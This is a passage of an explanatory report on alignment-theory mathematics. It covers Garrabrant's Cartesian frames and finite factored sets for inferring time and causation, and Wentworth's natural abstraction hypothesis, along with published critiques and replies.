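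Garrabrant and colleagues also leave probability and utility to later work. In their framework, neither an agent that can get a release published 99 times in 100 nor one that succeeds once in 100 can ensure publication. Engineers mostly deal with systems of the first kind, so a purely yes-or-no notion of control is of limited use to them.

### Later uses, and Garrabrant's own doubts

Garrabrant wrote in 2020 that he would be happy if a decent-sized group of alignment researchers used frames as naturally as they used Hutter's model of an agent. The Alignment Newsletter, which devoted an issue to the framework, also presented it as a paradigm. Garrabrant noted in September 2021 that Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild had rewritten the material for philosophers. The resulting paper suggests applications in decision theory and formal epistemology. Ramana Kumar mentions in the commentary on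 a talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, that he had formalised the results about frames in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. This makes the proofs more secure but does not establish whether "observe" is the right word for what they describe.

A few people have built on the framework. Posts that link to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* include a series on the boundaries of agents and one that treats frames as "generalised models". Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, uses frames to describe language models as simulators of many characters. He keeps the table but uses little of the algebra, and he gives the table one dimension for each character instead of two sides. He also adds a notion of "manageable" facts, which an agent can bring about with at least a certain probability given how the others behave.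 This partly supplies the missing probabilities. But Marks drops the division between agent and environment in his model of simulators because he considers it unimportant there. His main negative result, that one simulated character cannot prove another to be aligned by inspecting its design, comes from a known obstacle in logic and not from the theory of frames.

Recent work on agency returns to the problem that motivated Cartesian frames. Abel and colleagues argued in 2025 that agency is "frame-dependent", but by "frame" they mean a reference frame, not one of Garrabrant's tables. Of the choices they list, a Cartesian frame could record a system's boundary but not its goals or adaptation.

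Garrabrant soon moved on. He told Filan in June 2021 that finishing the work on frames had left him unsatisfied, because it took as basic something he thought should be derived. A frame assumes that each pairing of an agent's option with an environment's option leads to exactly one world, and that the two sides can be varied independently. Only one cell of the table ever comes true, so both assumptions are claims about what would have happened otherwise, which are the claims that most need explaining for an embedded agent. If an exact copy of Emmy is running somewhere in her environment, we cannot change her choice and leave every column as it was.

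Garrabrant arrived at factored sets while trying to explain when two things can vary independently, and he hoped to carry much of the work on frames over to them. He gave Filan a new definition of subagents as an example. A member is part of a team if, once we know the team's official output, learning more about the member's choices tells us nothing more about the world. Unlike the old definition, this one is symmetric between the member and the world, and Garrabrant conceded that something may have been lost in the change. He also admitted to feeling "a little more confused" than before about how to define an agent.

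He had mixed feelings about whether such work would be useful. In its favour, he said that he kept meeting the same obstacles when he worked on more practical questions. To make a system myopic, for example, one has to know what it means to optimise only locally, and he found that this required a better account of time and of the boundary between agent and environment.

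## Time and cause without variables given in advance, using finite factored sets

Judea Pearl's methods can sometimes tell from data alone which variables affect which others, but only after someone has chosen the variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that much of the result depends on this choice. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for instance, may then reason about the wrong variables. In the discussion of his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant used a standard illustration of Pearl's method, in which smoking leaves tar in the lungs and tar leads to cancer. Someone could instead describe the same patients by how much bad stuff is in their bodies and by the ratio of tar to cancer. These two numbers carry the same information as separate figures for tar and cancer, but it makes little sense to ask whether the amount of bad stuff causes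 the ratio or the ratio causes the amount.

Pearl's method therefore establishes that tar comes before cancer only relative to a list of variables. An embedded agent has nobody to give it that list. It could try to avoid choosing one by considering every variable it can define on the possible outcomes, but many of these variables are exact functions of one another. This case led Garrabrant to replace Pearl's graphs with finite factored sets.

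### Partitions and factorizations

Suppose a company records two facts about each user of its recommender. X is 1 if the user's feed is political and 0 if it isn't. Y is 1 if the user's political opinions are strong and 0 if they are mild. The four possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with X written first.

A partition divides these outcomes into non-overlapping parts. It plays the role of a variable, or of a question about the outcome with one part for each answer. A four-element set has 15 partitions, and three of them divide it into two pairs:

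- X separates {00, 01} from {10, 11}.
- Y separates {00, 10} from {01, 11}.
- Z separates {00, 11} from {01, 10}, so it records whether X and Y differ.

Garrabrant treats X, Y and Z alike, although we would usually think of Z as computed from X and Y, because if the company had recorded X and Z, it could have computed Y from them in the same way.

A factorization is a set of partitions, which Garrabrant calls factors. Each factor has at least two parts, and choosing one part from each factor always leaves exactly one outcome. X and Z form a factorization because each pair of answers to "is the feed political?" and "do feed and opinions differ?" identifies a single outcome. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

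The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the size of the set. Four outcomes therefore allow either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each, and this gives exactly four factorizations:

1. {W}, where W puts every outcome in a part of its own
2. {X, Y}
3. {X, Z}
4. {Y, Z}

### History, orthogonality and "before"

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which part an outcome is in. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history has at least one more factor.

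These relations depend on the factorization:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | What is strictly before what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | W | nothing |
| X, Y | X | Y | X, Y | X and Y are before Z |
| X, Z | X | X, Z | Z | X and Z are before Y |
| Y, Z | Y, Z | Y | Z | Y and Z are before X |

In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant compares a history to an event's past light cone in physics, the region of spacetime that could have influenced the event. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change at each step by fixed rules. If the factors are the cells of the starting grid, the history of a cell's state after one step consists of nine starting cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours. After two steps, the history consists of 25 starting cells, including those nine. The cell's state after one step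 is therefore strictly before its state after two, as we would expect.

### The central theorem

A probability distribution on a factored set has to make the factors independent. If the factors are X and Z, for example, the probability of the outcome 10 must be P(X = 1) × P(Z = 1).

Garrabrant's central theorem concerns orthogonality given some further information. Let A, B and C be any partitions of the set. A and B are orthogonal given C exactly when

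P(a and c) × P(b and c) = P(a and b and c) × P(c)

for all parts a of A, b of B and c of C, in every probability distribution on the factored set. The equation says that A and B are independent given C. So conditional orthogonality, which depends only on the factorization, holds exactly when conditional independence holds whatever the probabilities of the factors are.

Conditional orthogonality is defined using conditional histories. The history of A given a set of outcomes E is the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements. First, the factors must determine A for every outcome in E. Second, combining the values of these factors from any outcome in E with the values of all the other factors from any other outcome in E must give an outcome in E. A and B are orthogonal given C if, for each part of C, their histories given that part have no factor in common.

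Suppose the factors are X and Y, and we learn that they are equal, so E is {00, 11}. X alone determines X, but the history of X given E must also include Y, because combining the X of 00 with the Y of 11 gives 01, which is not in E. The history of Y given E likewise includes both factors. X and Y are therefore not orthogonal given E, although they are orthogonal without that condition. The same thing happens at a collider in a causal graph.

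D-separation has a theorem of the same form. Two sets of nodes are d-separated by a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third in every distribution that fits the graph. Garrabrant's theorem covers every partition of the set, including those that are functions of others, whereas the d-separation theorem covers only the nodes in the graph.

### Two bits

Suppose the company's records give these probabilities:

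| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| X = 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

We can't determine the direction of causation from a graph with only X and Y as nodes. P(X = 1) is 0.30 and P(Y = 1) is 0.34, so P(X = 1, Y = 1) would be 0.102 if X and Y were independent. It is 0.27, so they are dependent, but X might affect Y, Y might affect X, or something else might affect both.

Z records whether the two bits differ, which happens with probability 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. The probability that X is 1 and the bits differ is 0.03, which equals 0.30 × 0.10. The other three combinations of X and Z also match, so X and Z are independent. Y and Z are not independent, because the probability that Y is 1 and the bits differ is 0.07, and independence would require 0.34 × 0.10 = 0.034.

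Let us assume that X and Z are independent because they are orthogonal, and write h(X), h(Y) and h(Z) for the histories.

1. X and Z are orthogonal, so h(X) and h(Z) have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). None is in h(Z), so they are all in h(Y), and X is before Y.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same reasoning every factor in h(Z) is in h(Y).
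4. Z is not constant, so h(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is *strictly* before Y.

The argument works without specifying the factors, so it also holds for models with hidden structure, in which the four recorded outcomes are a simplified view of a larger factored set. Garrabrant says that X is before Y only if X is before Y in every such model that fits the facts about orthogonality.

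The chance of a mismatch helps explain the result. Opinions differ from the feed for 10% of users without a political feed (0.07/0.70) and 10% of users with one (0.03/0.30), so one random flip that ignores the feed is enough to produce opinions from feeds. Producing feeds from opinions would require a 4.5% chance of a mismatch for users with mild opinions and a 20.6% chance for those with strong ones. This is possible, but it would be a coincidence if the two rates were exactly right to make X independent of Z.

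Pearl's method would have reached a similar conclusion if given Z as a third variable, because X and Z are independent and both are related to Y, which is the pattern of a collider, X → Y ← Z. So the gain in this example comes from considering a variable that nobody had listed. Using functions of the recorded variables wasn't entirely new. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) credit Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens with a method of this kind for two binary variables.

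Garrabrant extends the argument to a third bit, such as whether the user clicks. If clicks depend on the first two bits only through opinions, but are not completely determined by them, he can prove that X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before the clicks. With only the three recorded variables, Pearl's method could not distinguish this chain from its reverse.

He also reads "before" as "more basic". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented colour words that mix two ordinary properties. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and blue or green, and is called "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Colour and bleenness determine the number, just as colour and number determine bleenness, so logic alone doesn't make either vocabulary more natural. But if colour and number are independent and bleenness depends on both, then by the argument above, colour and number come before bleenness.

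### When X is a fair coin

The inference fails if X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we keep the 10% chance of a mismatch, the table becomes:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

X and Z are still independent, but now Y and Z are too, since 0.05 = 0.5 × 0.1. By the argument above, X is strictly before Y, and by the same argument with X and Y exchanged, Y is strictly before X. These can't both be true, so at least one of these independences does not come from orthogonality.

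The assumption that fails is that the probabilities are in "general position", meaning that variables are independent only because of the structure and never because the numbers happen to work out. The algebra shows which numbers are a problem here. Let x be the probability that X = 1 and z the probability that Z = 1, with X and Z as the factors. Then

P(Y = 1 and Z = 1) − P(Y = 1) × P(Z = 1) = z(1 − z)(1 − 2x).

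Unless Z is certain, this is zero only when x = 1/2. For the first table, it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036. The theorem requires independence in *every* distribution on the factored set, so the exception at x = 1/2 doesn't contradict it.

Pearl's methods also assume that independences are not coincidences, but the assumption is less safe here because yes-or-no facts with probability 1/2 are so common. The table for feeds and opinions at the start of the report is one of these exceptions, since half of feeds were political and half of users had strong opinions. In the discussion of *Finite Factored Sets*, a commenter called cousin_it pointed out that any two yes-or-no facts with probability 1/2 meet the condition. If X is "this person is taller than the median" and Y is "this person is older than the median", X is independent of Z, but nobody would conclude that height comes before age.

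When x is close to 1/2, the dependence between Y and Z is hard to detect. If x is 0.49, the difference in the formula is only 0.0018, and the company would need data on nearly 28,000 users for that difference to reach two standard errors. With less data, the company could easily conclude that Y and Z are independent as well.

cousin_it also asked why some coincidences should count as evidence and others as accidents. Let X be whether someone has a car on Monday and Y whether they have one on Tuesday. Monday comes first, but if people without cars are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, X and Z are not independent and the method is silent. Garrabrant replied that he never claimed the converse, that X being before Y makes it independent of Z. He also agreed that "general position" is relative to a kind of structure. A causal graph allows some patterns without coincidence,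 factored sets allow more, and factored sets with added symmetries might allow more still. He suggested such symmetries as a way to handle fair coins, at the cost of a second source of independence besides orthogonality.

"Factored space models" shows that an independence is structural, not coincidental, if it holds under every sufficiently small change in the probabilities of the factors. The company could therefore compare countries where different shares of feeds are political. If X and Z are independent in all of them, a coincidence becomes much less plausible.

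### Variables that are functions of one another

The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles. Garrabrant and his co-authors use cases like this to show what goes wrong with graphs. Let E be the list of all the energies, T their average, and R the reading of a slightly unreliable thermometer that responds to T. Once we know T, E gives no further information about R. T also gives no further information about R once we know E, because we can calculate T from E. But E and T together clearly do give information about R.

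No graph can represent all three facts by d-separation, because d-separation obeys the intersection axiom. Under this axiom, if T separates E from R, and E separates T from R, then E and T together are separated from R even when we know neither. Probabilities can violate the axiom when one variable is a function of another. Conditional orthogonality can violate it too, so factored sets can represent the gas.

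An alternative is to use a separate causal model for each level of detail. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern do this in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), which defines several ways one model can be an abstraction of another. Garrabrant and colleagues want a single model that contains both the particles and the temperature, so they can ask whether a variable at one level is independent of a variable at another.

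"Factored space models" restates finite factored sets in terms of probability. The set of possible worlds becomes a product of smaller sets, the factors become independent background variables, and a further function specifies what an observer sees of each world. Conditional orthogonality becomes "structural independence", and "before" becomes "structural time". The paper gives Matthias Mayer's more elegant proof of the central theorem and shows in detail how the theory extends Pearl's.

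For example, the graph X → Y with two binary variables becomes a model with three factors: the value of X, the value Y would take if X were 0, and the value Y would take if X were 1. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, although an observer can distinguish only four outcomes. The history of X contains only the first factor, and the history of Y contains all three, so X is before Y.

The same construction works for any graph whose nodes each take finitely many values. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two sets of nodes are d-separated given a third exactly when the corresponding variables are structurally independent, and that one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it. The standard theorem about d-separation then follows from theirs. They also prove that a factored space model can match the independences of some distributions when no graph can. The restatement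 adds new mathematics because it extends a known theorem to variables the old one did not cover.

Garrabrant acknowledges that Pearl's framework can sometimes infer an order where factored sets cannot, because it relies on stronger assumptions about the variables. A factored set also has no arrows for an intervention to cut. If the factors are X and Z, we can change X and leave Z alone, but "what if this user had had strong opinions?" is ambiguous, because we could change Y by changing either X or Z. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if this ambiguity does not arise. In a graph, do(Y = 1) has a definite meaning, but only because Y has already been chosen as a node.

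In the discussion of the talk, Paul Christiano described factored sets as keeping the independent noise variables of Pearl's models without the graph. Every other variable in Pearl's models is ultimately a function of these noise variables. He also thought that the emphasis on sets instead of variables was a distraction. If he is right, the new part is the use of histories to define order and independence for arbitrary functions of the noise.

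### Is "before" about time?

cousin_it's main objection was about what the word "before" means. Bob opens ten envelopes and then tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on three envelopes and Bob's on ten, including her three, so by Garrabrant's definition Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's. But she learned it later, and from him.

The recommender has the same problem. Suppose 30% of users come from politically active families, and users' opinions match their family background 90% of the time. The company then looks up each user's background and shows political posts to exactly those from active families. The probabilities match those in the first table, so X is strictly before Y. Yet the feed came after the opinions and had no effect on them. A company that read "before" as "causes" would wrongly conclude that it could change users' opinions by changing their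 feeds.

Garrabrant replied that he understands a variable to be just the information it carries. The feed in this example carries the same information as the family background, which came first. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then offered several partial answers. One is that anything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X, so whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. "Before" can be defined this way, without mentioning histories.

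Another partial answer is that if X and Y are both nodes in a graph without exact functions or coincidences, then a path leads from X to Y. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) proves a result of this kind for structural causal models in which every variable depends partly on its own noise. The feed that copies family background violates this condition. If the company got 5% of backgrounds wrong, the feed would have its own noise and the independence would disappear. The probability that X is 1 and the bits differ would be 0.06, whereas independence would require about 0.045. Christiano made the same point about Alice, whose knowledge would no longer be before Bob's if she sometimes misheard him. The objection therefore applies to perfect copies, which are rare among people but common in software.

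Even in a simple computation, "before" in Garrabrant's sense can differ from the order in time. Garrabrant described a machine with two cells that leaves the first cell alone and, at each step, replaces the second with 1 if the two cells differ and 0 if they match. If the cells start out independent, with a 30% chance that the first is 1 and a 10% chance that the second is, then after one step the pair has the probabilities in the first table, and the method correctly puts the starting values first. But a second step restores the second cell to its starting value, so by Garrabrant's definition its value after two steps is strictly before its value after one.

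*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) stays much closer to the ordinary meaning of time. In its definition, a variable X precedes a variable Y if the last time X is measured always comes before the first time Y is measured. This correctly puts Bob's knowledge before Alice's, but it requires someone to know the times. Garrabrant's relation doesn't require them, and seems closer to "depends on fewer basic facts". That notion is useful, but "time" is a questionable name for it by Carnap's standard of similarity.

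### Infinite sets and the cost of searching

Garrabrant proved his theorem only for finite sets, which excludes quantities such as height or temperature if they can take any value in a range. He conjectured that it would extend to infinite sets with finitely many factors, but he expected trouble with infinitely many. For example, suppose we toss infinitely many coins. "Every coin lands heads" and "every coin lands tails" depend on the same coins, so they should not be orthogonal. But in any distribution that makes the coins independent, at least one of these events has probability zero, so the two events are independent.

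Mayer removed most of this limitation. His theorem allows any number of background variables, including continuous ones, provided we fix in advance which events have probability zero. He also extends the two-bit argument to ordinary numbers. Let V₁ be the heat a room gets from the sun and V₂ the heat it gets from a heater, and suppose that the total, V₁ + V₂, is independent of V₁. If this is not a coincidence and both quantities have noise of their own, the sun must affect the heater, presumably because a thermostat compensates for it. Mayer calls his version of this example a toy setting. Garrabrant had hoped to apply the theory to processes in continuous time, but Mayer doesn't yet know how to extend it to them.

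Searching for a factorization can also take a huge amount of computation. A set whose size is a prime number has only one factorization, but a set of 6 elements has 61, a set of 12 has more than 13 million, and a set of 24 has about 4.5 × 10²¹. The recorded outcomes may be a simplified view of a much larger set. For example, if someone tosses a coin and then rolls a six-sided die for heads or a ten-sided die for tails, there are 16 outcomes. The natural model also includes what the unrolled die would have shown, which makes 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 worlds.

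The two-bit proof avoids this by reasoning about every model at once. One could try to automate such proofs, but in 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether this could be done efficiently, or even whether a computer could always decide if one variable must be before another. Searching through models can refute such a claim by finding a counterexample, but confirming one this way requires knowing the size beyond which larger models add nothing new. Garrabrant pointed out that this limit must exist for any given set of outcomes, but he did not know how to calculate it.

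### Back to embedded agents

Garrabrant originally wanted to describe agents, and he meant the inference of time from data as a concrete demonstration. Filan opened AXRP's episode 9 (2021), his interview with Garrabrant, with the example of a chess game. Your next move affects the result, my guess about that affects my move, and my move affects yours. A graph of these effects looks like a loop.

Garrabrant proposes to remove the loop by treating a player's picture of the future as a coarser version of the future. A coarser partition never needs more factors than a finer one, so the picture can come before the player's decision, and the decision before the full result. This works if the picture is always right, but a real player sometimes predicts the wrong move, and then the picture is not an exact function of what happens. Like Alice when she mishears, the player has a source of error that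 the future need not depend on.

He also gives a new definition of observation. An agent's choice A observes a fact, with respect to the things the agent cares about, if A is orthogonal to whether the fact is true and, when the fact is false, A is orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely choose as if the fact were true. In one well-known puzzle, a reliable predictor decides whether to put money in a transparent box by predicting what the agent will do when it sees the contents. The agent's choice affects what is in the box, so the first condition fails and the agent does not observe the contents even though it can see them.

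To observe which of several possibilities holds, an agent must be able to split its policy into separate rules, one for each possibility. The agent with the umbrella can do this if all four policies are available, because it has one rule for rain and one for sun. But this definition has the same weakness as the one in Cartesian frames. If we delete one silly policy, the agent no longer counts as able to observe the weather, because two orthogonal rules with two options each need 2 × 2 = 4 policies and only three remain.

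Garrabrant had also hoped to apply factored sets to logical induction, his earlier work with colleagues on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. One obstacle is that four equally likely outcomes will probably come up often there, and factored sets can't handle them without the extra symmetries.

The page for the series of posts, also called *Finite Factored Sets*, promised further writing on embedded agency, but not much has followed. Almost all the posts that the Alignment Forum listed under *Finite Factored Sets* in 2026 date from 2021 to 2023, and most explain or extend the mathematics. "Factored space models" mentions two possible uses, understanding systems that reason about their own reasoning and describing agents by their goals, but it calls the first speculative and develops neither. In a review of the talk, the commenter habryka wrote that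 he had thought a good deal about factored sets over the previous year or two but kept going back to Pearl's diagrams. He wasn't sure why, though he suspected that his dislike of combinatorics was part of the reason.

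## Abstraction as information that survives at a distance

Garrabrant wanted to do without a list of variables that somebody supplies in advance. John Wentworth asks whether the world itself determines such a list, so that a person and an AI system learning about the same world would arrive at the same concepts. People divide what they see into trees, windows and cars, but a system built very differently might not. If it does, researchers can hope to find "tree" or "window" somewhere inside it and to state its goals in those terms. Otherwise, they may be unable to understand even a complete record of its internal workings.

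An abstraction, in John Wentworth's sense, is a summary that drops most of the detail about a thing and keeps what helps to predict other things. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview from May 2022, he splits his natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans already use, and that they consist of information that is still relevant far from its source. His theorems concern only the last claim.

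Wentworth also offers a puzzle about how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images made of a million black or white dots, and a rule for recognising apples has to answer yes or no for each one. Someone who began with no expectations and eliminated wrong rules one example at a time would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, but a small child needs only one or two. Children must therefore start with strong expectations about what kinds of thing have names, and he suggests that they expect names to refer to natural abstractions. The puzzle shows that these expectations exist, but they could come from the human brain rather than the world, in which case an AI system need not share them.

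The hypothesis also requires natural abstractions to be separate from one another. A spinning gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, and one could combine the two in endless ways, such as the speed times the square root of the temperature. If some minds used the speed and others used one of these mixtures, they would have trouble understanding each other despite tracking much the same facts. The hypothesis is that capable minds will pick the speed and the temperature.

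### What remains predictable in a box of gas

Soares, who had hoped for a similar theory while at MIRI, illustrates the idea with a box of gas. Someone measures the particles as well as they can and then has to predict one particle's velocity a long time later. Each collision magnifies any measurement error. If each one makes the error ten times larger, an observer who knows the velocities to 12 decimal places will lose track after about 12 collisions, and knowing them to 24 places only extends that to about 24. A molecule in ordinary air collides that many times in a few billionths of a second.

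But collisions don't change the total energy. An observer who knows the energy can still say how likely each velocity is, using the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard physics formula. Nobody can do much better without simulating every particle from nearly perfect measurements. A superintelligence and a physics student would both end up using energy because, as Soares points out, there is no further quantity, a "double-energy", that a slightly cleverer observer could use to improve the prediction a little more.

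Wentworth (2025) gives almost the same example in *The Plan* and adds the number of particles and the volume of the box. He calls the approach "territory-first" because the argument depends on how the gas behaves and contains very little about the mind observing it.

Energy is an unusually convenient case, though, because physical law conserves it exactly, which isn't true of objects like windows. Soares describes the "wild hope" that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are similar to energy but less tidy. The mathematics is supposed to describe what they have in common.

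### The telephone theorem

In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next, and the final message is usually nonsense. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the physical world as a large game of this kind. A thermometer across the room from a toaster measures the toaster's heat only through many layers of air, each affecting the next.

Suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player has a 5% chance of flipping it. After n steps, the chance that the bit differs from the original is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/2. The mutual information with the original falls quickly, whereas a bit that every player copies perfectly loses nothing:

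| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is wrong | Bits kept by the noisy copy | Bits kept by a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.09 | 1 |
| 20 | 44% | 0.01 | 1 |

If the players pass on both bits together, the message carries 1.71 bits of information about the original after one step and 1.01 after twenty. The total approaches 1 bit, which comes from the perfectly copied bit.

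The general argument is short. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message after n steps. Each message depends only on the one before it, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never rise. It also can't fall below zero. It must therefore level off, and once it has nearly done so, each further step loses almost nothing. Wentworth then shows that if a step loses nothing at all, the information it passes on is carried by some feature of the message that is the same before and after:

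fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

He calls this a deterministic constraint. In the game of telephone, the length of the message might be such a feature. For the gas, the "messages" are snapshots of all the particles at successive moments, and the features are energy, particle number and volume.

Information can survive a noisy chain without an exact constraint if there are enough copies. Suppose you cut two new pieces of string to match an original, throw the original away, and repeat this with each new piece, with a typical error of 1 mm per cut. After 100 rounds, each string is typically off by about 10 mm. But the errors partly cancel in the average of all the strings. The first round adds 1/2 mm² to the variance of the average, the second adds 1/4 and the third adds 1/8, so the total never exceeds 1 mm². The average therefore stays within about 1 mm of the original length, however many rounds there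 are.

A commenter on the post gave what they called an uncharitable summary of the theorem: to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀, which is true by definition, and these probabilities eventually stop changing, because information can't keep being lost forever. This describes the mathematics fairly. The feature fₙ in the proof is just that list of probabilities, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the list is short or that anyone would recognise it as a concept such as "tree". The theorem does give a useful warning about partial information, since information that passes through each step with 95% reliability can be mostly lost after twenty steps.

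### Redundancy and resampling

The telephone theorem requires a choice of layers. In an example from the AXRP interview, a house might beam *The Simpsons* out of one antenna and the residents' heart rates out of another, so what survives depends on which direction the layers run. Wentworth removed this choice in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) by looking for information that is present in many places at once. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal, or learn from almost any pencil that pencils have graphite cores.

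The test for redundancy is to throw information away and see whether the rest of the system can restore it.

1. Start with many variables and a value for each.
2. Pick one variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new value from the probabilities that all the other variables imply.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Whatever the final values still reveal about the starting values is the redundant information.

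For example, let one variable be a coin toss and the other a written record of it. If the record is always right, the process never loses information, because each variable can be restored from the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each replacement has a 10% chance of introducing an error. After the coin has been replaced five times, it carries less than 0.01 bits of information about the original toss. With the gear, a discarded patch gets a new value that matches the rotation of all the other patches, which preserves the rotation but loses the exact jiggling of the patch's atoms.

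Wentworth sketched a proof that once we know everything that survives resampling, parts of the system that are far enough apart are independent. In the gear, once we know the rotation, observing one patch doesn't help us predict a distant one. This improves on the telephone theorem because the same summary works however we draw the layers. He concluded that the physical part of his hypothesis, that a small summary captures what matters far away, was "now basically proven", provided the proofs held up and the remaining loopholes were not critical.

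One loophole is that information can survive many rounds of resampling but still eventually disappear. Suppose 10,000 people measure a stick, each with a typical error of 1 mm, and we alternately resample the stick's length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. The average drifts by about 0.014 mm per round. After 100 rounds it has moved about 0.14 mm, so the length has survived. After a million rounds it has moved about 14 mm, and the original length is lost. More measurements make the length last longer, but for any fixed number it is eventually lost. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth wrote that he would mostly ignore such subtleties and hope that a mathematician would sort them out.

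### Soares's objection about windows

Soares questioned Wentworth at length about this theorem and published his doubts in 2023. He first offered a counterexample that repeated a single variable, and Wentworth answered that the variables must all be different, which meant the theorem needed infinitely many of them. Soares then found a case where the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite systems, so one could not treat the theorem as an approximate statement about large finite systems. He asked how the theorem could then apply to windows, since there are only finitely many.

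Wentworth acknowledges in his post that resampling eventually erases all information from a finite system if the system has some chance of being in every possible combination of states. Applied literally to the world's windows, the definition therefore implies that they have no redundant information.

Wentworth had said he was aiming for a physicist's rigour, not a mathematician's. Soares replied that physicists get away with loose mathematics because their equations work for finite systems and cause trouble only at infinity, while Wentworth's theorem worked at infinity and established nothing about finite systems. He also worried that it was circular to define "window" as whatever one could infer about one window from all the others, since one must already know which things are windows.

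In practice, the time erasure takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a large system can keep information for as long as anybody cares about, but the theorem does not include this practical time limit. Wentworth conceded that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite systems. Soares thought the theorem could probably be repaired and wanted to see it done. Wentworth's later work on natural latents does provide results for finite systems.

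### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

Three other alignment researchers, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, examined the whole programme in 2023. They thought the subject important, and they wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem, which nobody had done in the year and a half since Wentworth sketched it. Their criticisms are more damaging because they had made the claims exact.

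They also objected to the infinite limits, but for a different reason from Soares. A gear's rotation speed is useful to someone a few feet away. In another galaxy, or a trillion years from now, it is an irrelevant detail that noise has wiped out. Taken literally, a theorem about infinite distance therefore discards almost every concept that people use. They wanted a theory of middle distances that would establish whether there are distinct levels of detail or only a gradual loss. Wentworth said he totally agreed and had been working on finite cases for a couple of months.

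He also agreed that his results ignored how a mind stores information. As with the two hashed numbers, high mutual information doesn't help anyone who can't decode it, so two systems could hold the same information about trees without either being able to use the other's concept.

#### Which variables?

Redundancy is defined for a list of variables, and changing the list can create or destroy it. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that tend to be on the same side of a line. Suppose their positions follow bell curves of equal width with a correlation of 0.9. Each position then carries about 1.2 bits of information about the other, so some information is redundant. But we could also describe the pair by their midpoint and the distance from one to the other. These two numbers determine both positions and are independent, so nothing in this description is redundant. Garrabrant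 illustrated the same difficulty with tar and cancer.

Wentworth replied that physics determines which variables to use. Things directly affect only what is near them, so the natural variables describe small patches of space and time. It makes no sense to use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches, and no animal's senses deliver such mixtures. We can still describe each patch in different ways, but this is harmless because it doesn't change how much information the patches carry about one another. Physicists who try to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction have a similar problem and also appeal to locality.

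Jenner was not persuaded, because physicists routinely describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. This is a very reasonable description, yet the centre of mass depends on every particle, however far apart they are. He added that a series of small local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can combine into a change to the whole system, so it isn't clear which changes count as local.

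A defender of Wentworth might expect locality to work better for some concepts than for others. It works well for a gear or a window because one can look at any patch of the object. Numbers are harder to account for this way. One commenter pointed out that a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on a bedroom floor are three things, but one can't find the "three" by looking at the rug.

Copies cause a further problem. If a company backs up every file once, every detail in every file becomes redundant, including the typing errors. Discarding several variables at a time avoids this, because only information with many copies survives, but someone has to decide how many copies are enough.

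#### Claims that went beyond the theorems

The telephone theorem does not limit the size of the summary. A chain that copies the whole message perfectly at every step satisfies the theorem, and its "summary" is the entire message. So the theorems had not shown that small summaries exist, which was the claim Wentworth had called basically proven. His post mentioned that he had yet to deal with the "dimension" of the summary, but he listed this among the details to be filled in, while Chan, Lang and Jenner considered it the substance of the claim.

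Wentworth accepted this. He said he had been overexcited and had assumed from his experience of physics that there would be few deterministic constraints. In hindsight he thought this assumption was perhaps not true in general.

Wentworth also generalised an old theorem of statistics. Roughly, if a short summary of a large body of data contains everything relevant to some unknown quantity, then the data's probabilities have a simple algebraic form. He hoped to show that natural abstractions always lead to this form, which would have made them much easier to compute. His proof turned out to be wrong, and he told the three critics that he put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. Soares thought the same theorem assumed the interesting part, which is that a short summary exists.

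#### Few experiments

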